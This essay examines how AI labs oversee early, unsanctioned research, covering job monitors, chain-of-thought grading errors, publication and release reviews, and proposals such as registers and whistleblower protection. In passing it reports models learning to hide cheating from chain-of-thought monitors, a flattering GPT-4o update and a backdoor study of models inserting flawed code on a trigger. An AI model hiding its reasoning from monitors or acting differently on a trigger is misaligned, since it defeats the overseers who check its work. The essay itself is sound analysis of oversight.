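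Control Room therefore lets OpenAI halt almost any experiment that uses a model, whoever started it. But a job runs to the end unless the monitoring system or a member of staff stops it. The system also tracks jobs in which models generate output, so it may miss research that doesn't require any. For example, a researcher can test a new pre-training method by training two small models, one with the new method and one without, and measuring how well each predicts a passage of text that neither has seen.

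OpenAI has not said that a research job needs an approved safety case before it starts. It comes closest in its September guidelines, where it asks for the documentation before a frontier run continues, but the run may already have begun by then. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules. The firmest conditions apply to the Astra model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and it required an alignment test before more staff could use the model.

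Anthropic is trying to let outsiders see more of its internal research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could catch a risk that those teams had misjudged, but they would probably have more trouble finding a project that the teams had never heard of.

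### Broken rules that nobody noticed

A lab can know about a job and still not realise that it breaks a rule. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed such cases, and they happened during the training of major models, where many people were paying attention.

The cases concern the *chain of thought*, the steps a reasoning model writes out before its answer. Monitors read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI therefore had a policy against grading the chain of thought during training.

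In 2026 OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded models' reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of the company's smaller or faster models, all of which it had already released. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that OpenAI consulted, explains the cause. The graders were language models that scored transcripts for the reward, and some of them had access to the reasoning as well as the answer. OpenAI discovered the problem only after it built a program to detect this fault and scanned past runs with it.

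Anthropic made a similar mistake. It reported in a risk update that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward system during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error affected far fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such failures would be far more dangerous with stronger models, especially as a few people try to supervise more and more AI work. It also acknowledges that the damage to the conclusions of Anthropic's risk report is limited because the report relied little on readable reasoning.

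None of these was a bottom-up project, and nobody seems to have hidden anything. That makes the delay more worrying, because an employee running a small experiment attracts far less attention than the team behind a flagship. But OpenAI's program worked on old records, so a lab that keeps good logs can go back and find a problem everybody missed, if it knows what to search for. A scan for graders that read the chain of thought won't find a new method that nobody has thought to worry about.

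### Publication review

Researchers at most large labs need permission to publish, so somebody outside the team has a reason to read about the work when it becomes a paper. The reviewers see a draft, usually after the experiments are over. They can ask for changes, delay the paper or block it.

Google's review process became widely known in December 2020 because of a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, co-wrote the paper. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before its deadline. He said it went to the conference before they had commented, and that it ignored relevant research. Gebru had objected to a demand that she withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted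 her resignation. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review.

Le Roux's description suggests a check for secrets, from which a safety reviewer would learn very little. But Reuters reported later that month that Google had added a review for sensitive topics. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as analysing faces or sorting people by race, gender or politics. As written, the rule applied at the idea stage, before any chips were in use. However, researchers had to recognise that their subject was on the list, and most people would not consider "a better way to train a model on mathematics" a sensitive subject.

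Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules for a different reason, to avoid helping competitors, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 after speaking to seven current and former researchers. Generative AI papers that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues to approve them. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now. A former employee said Google DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, though a person close to the company told the newspaper that it does not block papers on security flaws. Google DeepMind said that it remained committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

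Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish work on improving AI capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress across the industry.

These policies may well slow the spread of a dangerous method, but publication review doesn't control how the lab itself uses it. Google DeepMind could embargo a paper for six months and use the technique in Gemini during that time. If researchers expect a refusal, many won't write the paper, so reviewers will see fewer projects as the rules get stricter.

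### Meena and LaMDA

Google's early chatbot project came to the attention of people who could block a release, and they did so more than once. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, began working on a chatbot as a side project, according to a 2023 Wall Street Journal account. If he used Google's 20 per cent time, the project was permitted.

He found collaborators, and in January 2020 the team published a paper on Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights. It scored 79 per cent on a measure of how sensible and specific its replies were, compared with 86 per cent for people. The team had trained Meena for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores in Google's own AI chips, so by then the company had given the project much more than one engineer's spare time.

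Google let the team publish the paper but would not let the public try the chatbot. In its announcement, Google said it was not offering even a research demonstration because safety and bias were still a challenge. The Journal reported that executives repeatedly turned the team down, at least once because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, had joined the effort by then. He circulated a memo, "Meena Eats the World", predicting that the technology could replace Google's search engine. The team trained the chatbot with more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, and Google presented it at its developer conference in May 2021. Shazeer and De Freitas wanted to put it into Google Assistant and asked to offer a public demonstration. Google refused again. Sundar Pichai personally asked them to stay,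 according to the Journal, but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left late in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022.

CNBC reported that in December 2022, after ChatGPT came out, Dean told a staff meeting that Google was moving more conservatively because wrong answers could damage its reputation much more than a start-up's.

This review worked as a check on Google's own products. Senior people knew about the chatbot, objected to it on safety grounds and kept it from the public for about three years. But they did not stop the research, which Google kept funding, and they could not stop the two researchers from building something similar elsewhere. Families later sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had harmed their children, in some cases fatally. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate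 company whose models Google had never designed or managed.

The same sort of objection counted for less once Google had a rival. Google launched Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, in March 2023. The New York Times reported the next month that two of the company's reviewers had recommended against the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, who ran their group, edited their report before senior executives saw it, and people familiar with the matter said she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks that the reviewers had missed. She also said that Bard was an experiment, so it was not the reviewers' job to decide whether to launch it.

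### How OpenAI's board heard about ChatGPT

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, but it may learn about an important project after many junior employees do. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and he returned within days. She said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that OpenAI had not told the board before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the board learned about it on Twitter.

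Altman said he disagreed with her recollection. Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or security. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, added in The Economist that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

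Their reply is consistent with Toner's account of how she found out, and it helps explain why nobody thought to tell the board. ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier versions but not dramatically more capable, so a review designed to catch new models with dangerous abilities could reasonably have passed over it. But a director who wanted to know how OpenAI was about to affect the world would have cared a great deal about the release, because ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months.

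A reported test of GPT-4 raised a more serious problem. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4.

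Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company corrected itself, saying that Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them later.

OpenAI's board had the power to remove the chief executive, but it learned about the missing approval through a chance conversation. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped a director in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the approval. Nobody had mentioned it in the meeting.

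Hagey reported two other disputes about safety board review. Altman told directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that according to the company's lawyers a new version, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go to the safety board. When she checked, OpenAI's top lawyer said he did not know where Altman had got that impression. Toner has also said that Altman gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new leadership rejected her wider account and again cited WilmerHale, which concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

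In these cases, people at or near the top of two very large companies decided whether to send work for review, and nobody was hiding a private experiment from a manager.

### The committees that review a release

OpenAI has since given its committees clearer duties. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and a Safeguards Report on how the company would protect against the risks. The group weighs both and advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision.

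The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has more formal power. OpenAI said in September 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that it could delay a launch until they had addressed its concerns. In 2025 the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release. Altman no longer sits on the committee, so it is more independent than OpenAI's managers, who still brief it.

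Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research and collaborations, as well as products, against Google's AI principles. The company says the council advises on its highest-impact work, so a project probably won't reach the council until someone thinks it could have a high impact.

Even when work reaches reviewers, they may have too little time to assess it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days for assessments that used to take months. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

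That same month, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter people and agree with them far too readily. The company's account shows how small changes in method can get through a release review. The update combined several training changes that had each looked useful separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users went well, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it trusted the good results and released the update. It began withdrawing the update three or four days after the release, and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even if the numbers looked good.

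The reviewers had access to the model, and some had noticed the problem. If the rating-based reward had started as one researcher's idea, the review would have assessed its effects only together with those of everyone else's changes.

In summer 2026 a dispute broke out over who does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI split the team's duties by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with one person responsible for biological risks, for example, and another for cybersecurity.

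OpenAI denied the Financial Times story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw the story. They seem to agree that specialists in different teams now hold the main responsibilities, but disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

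Constantin argued that no single team had the whole picture any more. OpenAI could answer that Jain does. The change could help or hurt oversight of bottom-up research. A cybersecurity specialist working beside researchers might hear about an experiment sooner than a separate safety team would. But the researcher with the self-correcting model thinks she is working on mathematics, and none of the three subject leaders has an obvious reason to ask her about the model.

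### Someone has to submit the work

The table shows how work gets to each set of reviewers and what they can do about it.

| Review | How the work gets there | What the reviewers see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job monitoring at OpenAI | Automatically, if the model and tools meet the rules | Signs that a model is misbehaving | The job |
| Safety documentation at OpenAI | The team behind a frontier reinforcement learning run writes it | The team's argument, and a colleague's dissent | The run |
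| Publication review at Google DeepMind | A researcher submits a paper | A draft | The paper, but not use of the method |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Staff responsible for a model prepare reports | Capabilities and safeguards | Nothing directly; it advises leaders |
| OpenAI's board committee | Company leaders brief it | Safety evaluations of major releases | A release |

Only the first review works without a person deciding that something is worth reviewing, and it does not look for discoveries. For all the others, someone has to write the paper, prepare the report or tell the board. Someone may skip this to avoid a refusal, but the more common reasons are probably innocent. Taylor and Summers, for example, thought of ChatGPT as a new way to use an old model. A researcher who sees her idea as a small improvement in mathematics would make the same kind of judgement with less information.

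People submit work when they want something in return, as Masoudnia's interviewees did when they needed approval or resources. A researcher who needs more chips will describe her project to whoever controls them. She has much less reason to approach a safety committee that can delay her work but can't give her chips.

Publication used to give researchers a personal reason to describe their methods to someone outside the team, because a paper can make a career. The FT's sources said that the stricter publication rules had contributed to some departures from Google DeepMind. A researcher who expects to wait six months and may then be refused has less reason to write up her method. If she doesn't, a safety reviewer who might have read the draft will have to learn about the method some other way.

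## Would closer oversight of research work, and what would it cost?

A lab or a regulator would notice bottom-up projects earlier if it oversaw research as well as finished models. Researchers might have to register an experiment before running it, or let an AI system read their code. Banks and biology laboratories have had comparable rules for years. Those rules catch work that people recognise as risky, but a researcher who thinks her project is harmless may not report it. Closer oversight would also take up researchers' time and reduce their privacy, and it could silence the colleagues who are often the first to know about a project.

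### Ways to look at research itself

Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 28 mechanisms for a more drastic purpose, which is to let governments check that nobody is breaking an international ban on some kinds of AI research. He leaves open which kinds would be banned. Some of the mechanisms, such as spying and sting operations, could find secret projects. Most of those in the table are for organisations that have declared themselves and accepted inspection, as a frontier lab presumably would.

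| Mechanism | How it works | Earliest stage it reaches | How an unsanctioned project could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Researchers describe their plans to reviewers before starting | Idea | The researcher doesn't register it, or describes only its harmless purpose |
| Automated code review | An AI reads code, experiment logs and research documents | Small experiment | The code is on a private machine, or the AI misses what is new about it |
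| Resident auditors | Outside inspectors work full-time inside the lab | Small experiment in principle, large-scale test in practice | A few people can't follow hundreds of small experiments |
| Staff attestations | Employees from several divisions sign that no banned research is under way | Any stage, but only at the next signing | The people who sign don't know about it |
| Record-keeping | The lab keeps notes, code changes and compute records for inspectors | Any stage that leaves a record, but afterwards | Nobody knows what to search for |
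| Review of training code | Inspectors check large runs for unfamiliar methods | Large-scale test | The method never needs a large run |
| Whistleblowing | Somebody who knows about the work reports it | Idea | Nobody else knows, or those who do are unworried or afraid |

Checking compliance with a ban would be easier than overseeing a working lab. If all new training methods were illegal, a reviewing AI would only have to spot that a method was new. At a lab that pays people to invent methods, new ones would appear constantly, so the AI would have to judge which could be dangerous. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, which would count as success for the governments that signed the ban but would ruin any lab that wanted to carry on.

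Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental rule-breaking. It also takes away an excuse, because anyone who ran a banned experiment must have either got it past the reviewers or bypassed them. But he concedes that where research will lead is hard to predict. A reviewer would probably approve the self-correction researcher's plan as a mathematics project, but its entry in the register might still be useful later. If her small model turned out to be good at finding security flaws, the safety team could search the register for everyone who had tried something similar.

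Scher points to clinical trials as a precedent for registration. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results in a public register within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito and two colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41 per cent had met the deadline and 64 per cent had reported at all, even though the authorities already knew about the trials and the organisations running them had lawyers. An AI lab could enforce a register more easily, since it could refuse chips to any job without an entry.

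Automated code review depends less on researchers' judgement. The reviewing AI could report that some code contained a new training algorithm without showing outside inspectors the company's secrets. But Scher notes that the inspectors would need proof that all the code had been reviewed, and that the AI would have to be competent and hard to trick.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But a power plant does much the same thing every day, and its inspectors know what normal operation looks like. An auditor at a frontier AI lab would learn most from the meetings where leaders allocate chips, though those meetings concern projects that have already outgrown a small experiment. The auditors that six companies have promised the White House could at least ask to attend.

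Staff attestations take little effort. Scher suggests getting signatures from five or more employees in different divisions, and compares them to the financial reports that American chief executives must personally certify. He thinks a highly competent adversary would easily defeat them. They could also miss an unsanctioned project without anyone lying, because five honest employees might sign without having heard of it. The requirement might still help if it led a cautious manager to ask everyone what they were working on before the statement was signed.

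Records help most when somebody later learns what to look for. The LessWrong post *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* proposes that labs log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of deception and follow up anything worrying. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI tested this kind of analysis by replaying the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. But OpenAI built those monitors after the incident, so it already knew what such an attack looked like. Scher also suggests a cryptographically signed ledger of a lab's code, which would make it difficult to rewrite a project's history.

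The review of training code is the closest to the checkpoint argument, which relies on projects needing permission to use a lot of chips. Scher's version targets a group that develops a method on a small secret cluster and then wants to use it on a big, monitored one. Inspectors would read the code for the big run and ask about any method they did not recognise. At a lab, this would shift the discussion from how many chips a project needs to what its method does. The review would still miss a week of post-training on 64 chips, unless the rule covered every run that started from the lab's best weights.

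### Banks and their lists of models

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and a bank can lose a lot of money by relying on a bad model. In 2011 American regulators told banks to keep comprehensive information on their models, including those being developed for use. According to the law firm Davis Polk, bank examiners long treated this guidance as if it were law.

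On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the earlier guidance with a much looser version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an inventory of models "under development or in use" as common industry practice. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices that result from badly managed models. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents from it as too new and fast-changing. The OCC, which regulates national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

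Some of the banks' practices would transfer well to an AI lab. A bank can put a minor model on its list and do little more than watch whether people start to rely on it. A lab might treat most small experiments the same way. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and senior enough to get something changed. OpenAI's dissenting reports on training runs are similar.

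An unsanctioned project would enter the inventory rather late. A model "under development" is normally one that somebody intends to use, and the agencies say good development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. A bottom-up project often has no clear purpose for its first few weeks. The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, so an analyst can do a lot of work before she has anything to list.

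Outsiders can't easily tell how complete banks' inventories are, because examiners' findings are confidential. In the best-known failure, the bank knew about the model and had reviewed it, but nobody had checked it properly. In January 2012 JPMorgan's investment office in London adopted a new model of how much it could lose in a day, and the reported risk fell by about half. The bank's internal reviewers had approved the model even though it ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the market seem less volatile than it was. The office went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

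### Biologists who flag their own work

Biologists face a problem closer to that of AI labs, because an experiment meant to help people can also show somebody how to harm them. The standard example of such *dual-use research* is making a flu virus spread more easily to learn which natural strains pose a threat. A US policy that took effect in 2015 required researchers at federally funded institutions to check whether their work used any of 15 dangerous agents and could have any of seven listed effects, such as making a vaccine useless. They had to refer work that met both conditions to a review committee at their institution.

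A broader version was due to begin on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to add tougher enforcement, including the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

These rules apply at the idea stage, earlier than any AI rules now in force. This is possible because biologists broadly agree on which microbes are dangerous, so a researcher can check whether hers is listed. AI researchers have no such list of dangerous methods. "Rewarding a model for catching its own mistakes" would fit poorly on one, since most versions of it would be harmless and some would make models safer.

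Even with a list, researchers and officials disagree about what needs flagging. In 2022 a team at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant on an early strain of the COVID-19 virus, and the hybrid killed 80 per cent of the infected mice in one experiment. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. But an official at the federal institute that had funded some of the team's research told STAT News that the institute had not known about the experiment and would have wanted to discuss it first. The university answered that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to disclose it. It could also argue that the hybrid was less dangerous than the early strain, which killed all the mice infected with it.

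A different rule, triggered by results, also led to a dispute. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, on the condition that researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a routine report in 2018. A lab that set a similar rule for jumps in a model's test scores would have to decide in advance who measures them, on which tests, and whether including a result in a routine report counts as reporting it.

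The hardest part is predicting what research will lead to. In January 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the rules for research that might create a pandemic pathogen. The rules covered work "reasonably anticipated" to do so, but did not explain how researchers and funders should decide what was reasonable. The researcher with the self-correcting model would have the same difficulty, and far less science to draw on.

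### Does control end hidden work?

Globocnik and Salomo come closest to testing this, although not at AI labs. They used a field survey to study how bootlegging relates to four management practices: freedom to choose one's own direction, a formal process for early ideas, rewards for innovation, and sanctions. They also measured how confident employees felt about developing an idea and winning support for it. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once and so can separate the direct effect of a formal process from any effect through confidence.

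Freedom, rewards and confidence were each associated with more bootlegging. A formal process for early ideas was linked to greater confidence, and so to more bootlegging, but also to employees being less likely to gather their own resources or go round official channels to promote an idea. The main conclusions do not include any effect of sanctions. Because the study is a survey, it shows which practices and behaviours occur together, but it can't prove what would happen if a firm introduced a new form.

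Other evidence also suggests that paperwork alone does not end hidden work. Neptune's scientists had plenty of unofficial projects even though managers audited their time. In the later study of 124 firms, bootlegging was less common where senior managers were involved. Managers may find out more by talking to researchers about half-formed ideas than by collecting timesheets.

A compulsory register would also make some permitted work unsanctioned. At a lab where researchers choose their own experiments, a quick test on a Saturday is normally allowed, but under the new rule it would break company policy if nobody registered it. A researcher might not register a test because she expects it to fail. If the results look very good two weeks later, she can't register it without admitting that she broke the rule, so she may hide the project for another month.

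In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A lab could likewise accept late entries without punishing anyone, at least for small experiments.

Who could read the register would also matter. If managers can look up an entry and cancel the project, researchers have the same reason to hide a project that most of Masoudnia's interviewees had, the fear of an early refusal. The lab could show early entries only to safety staff, who could stop a project because it was dangerous but not because they thought it was a waste of time. Researchers would use the register only if they trusted the company to keep to this.

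### What closer oversight would cost

Oversight takes time, and researchers run many small experiments. If a lab had 1,000 researchers who each ran ten small experiments a week, and registering each experiment took five minutes, the lab would spend about 830 hours a week on registration, or the work of 21 full-time people. The burden might be much smaller if the AI agent that sets up an experiment also filled in the form.

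The reviewers' workload depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose five of those 10,000 experiments need human review. If a screening AI finds four of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, people must read about 104 reports. At half an hour each, that is 52 hours a week, which two reviewers could manage. If the AI wrongly flagged 10 per cent, the reading would take about 500 hours a week and require a dozen reviewers, who would probably start to skim.

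The lost discoveries are harder to count. HP would have lost a successful product if Chuck House's team had obeyed David Packard. An idea that looks silly in its first week may not survive a review, and some of the people who first heard about the Transformer were not encouraging. A lab can avoid much of this harm if it asks researchers to give notice of new work rather than seek permission. The researcher submits her entry and starts at once, and somebody contacts her only if there is a problem. Some people will still drop ideas because the form puts them off, and the lab will have no record of those ideas.

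Some of the stronger measures Scher discusses would be intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure rooms where they could not bring their own phones. Intelligence agencies and defence contractors already work like this, but their staff knew it when they applied. Frontier researchers can easily find another job, and a lab that watched them more closely than its rivals would probably lose some. Scher warns that, without safeguards, people could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He also observes that watching AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. As agents do more of the research, a lab could learn more from the agents' logs and less from its employees' screens, although the logs also contain what the employees typed.

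Closer oversight could slow down safety research in particular, because much of it also starts with individuals. Before joining OpenAI, three safety researchers worked with people from several companies to start a paper on why labs should keep models' reasoning readable. Safety experiments can also look worse than they are. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained models to behave well until they saw a trigger and then insert flaws into code, to test whether safety training would remove this behavior. It often did not. An automated reviewer would have flagged that project, but might not have flagged an experiment to make a model better at mathematics. A lab could give safety teams faster review, but other researchers would soon learn to describe their work as safety research.

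Opponents of early oversight can also argue that small experiments are harmless and that waiting for the large-scale test would save everyone a lot of trouble. Like the checkpoint argument, this is mostly true of new pre-training methods but not of cheap changes to a strong model. A lab could therefore exempt small models trained from scratch and register only work that modifies its most capable models or gives them new tools. Its computers already record which weights a job loads, so the lab could apply this rule without asking researchers to predict anything. The rule would miss the self-correcting model with 8 billion weights, because that model was far from the lab's best when the project began.

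### Employees who know

The researcher with the self-correcting model has an office-mate who has known about it for months, without any register or monitoring software. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects, and notes that whistleblowing invades privacy very little. Whistleblowing can reveal a project while it is still an idea, if someone who knows about it is worried enough to speak and safe enough to do so.

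The law gives the office-mate patchy protection. SB 53's protection for safety staff probably doesn't cover him. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but an experiment with a new training method usually doesn't breach the Act. A broader federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, covered reports that a company had failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, whether or not anyone had broken a law.

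Money is another incentive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and Scher puts the total paid at more than $2 billion since 2010. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000. A frontier researcher can earn more than that in a year, and could lose their job by speaking up.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes a June 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, about half of them anonymous, asked companies for stronger promises. They wanted companies to agree not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Few people would go public over a colleague's half-finished experiment. An office-mate is more likely to mention it to someone on the safety team,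 or to ask a friend outside the company whether he is right to worry.

In autumn 2026 a dispute at OpenAI made both of those conversations look riskier. On 1 October the company confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

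Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

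Wang said the reason she was given concerned an executive's email. She had access to it for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. According to the letter, she then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and top executives, understood that senior people supported it, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

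Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly dismissed them after checking their personal phones and finding that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. The company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are consistent with either account, because people use them both to hide leaks and as an ordinary precaution. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and it has an interest in secrecy because a leaked design could help a competitor or a hostile government.

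If Balesni's account is right, his work resembled a tolerated project. Senior people knew about it and seemed to approve, but he apparently had no written permission specifying what he could share. Such an arrangement leaves an employee exposed if someone senior changes their mind. The letter asks OpenAI to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help honest staff whichever side is right about these three.

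Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, Korbak and his co-authors fear that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Korbak's group is hardly neutral, but an employee who can't tell which conversation got somebody fired may well avoid all such conversations. Monitoring can make this worse, because the logs that would reveal a hidden experiment could also reveal who told the safety team about it.

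On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. Their letter, which Constantin describes, cites the *New York Times* as reporting that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.
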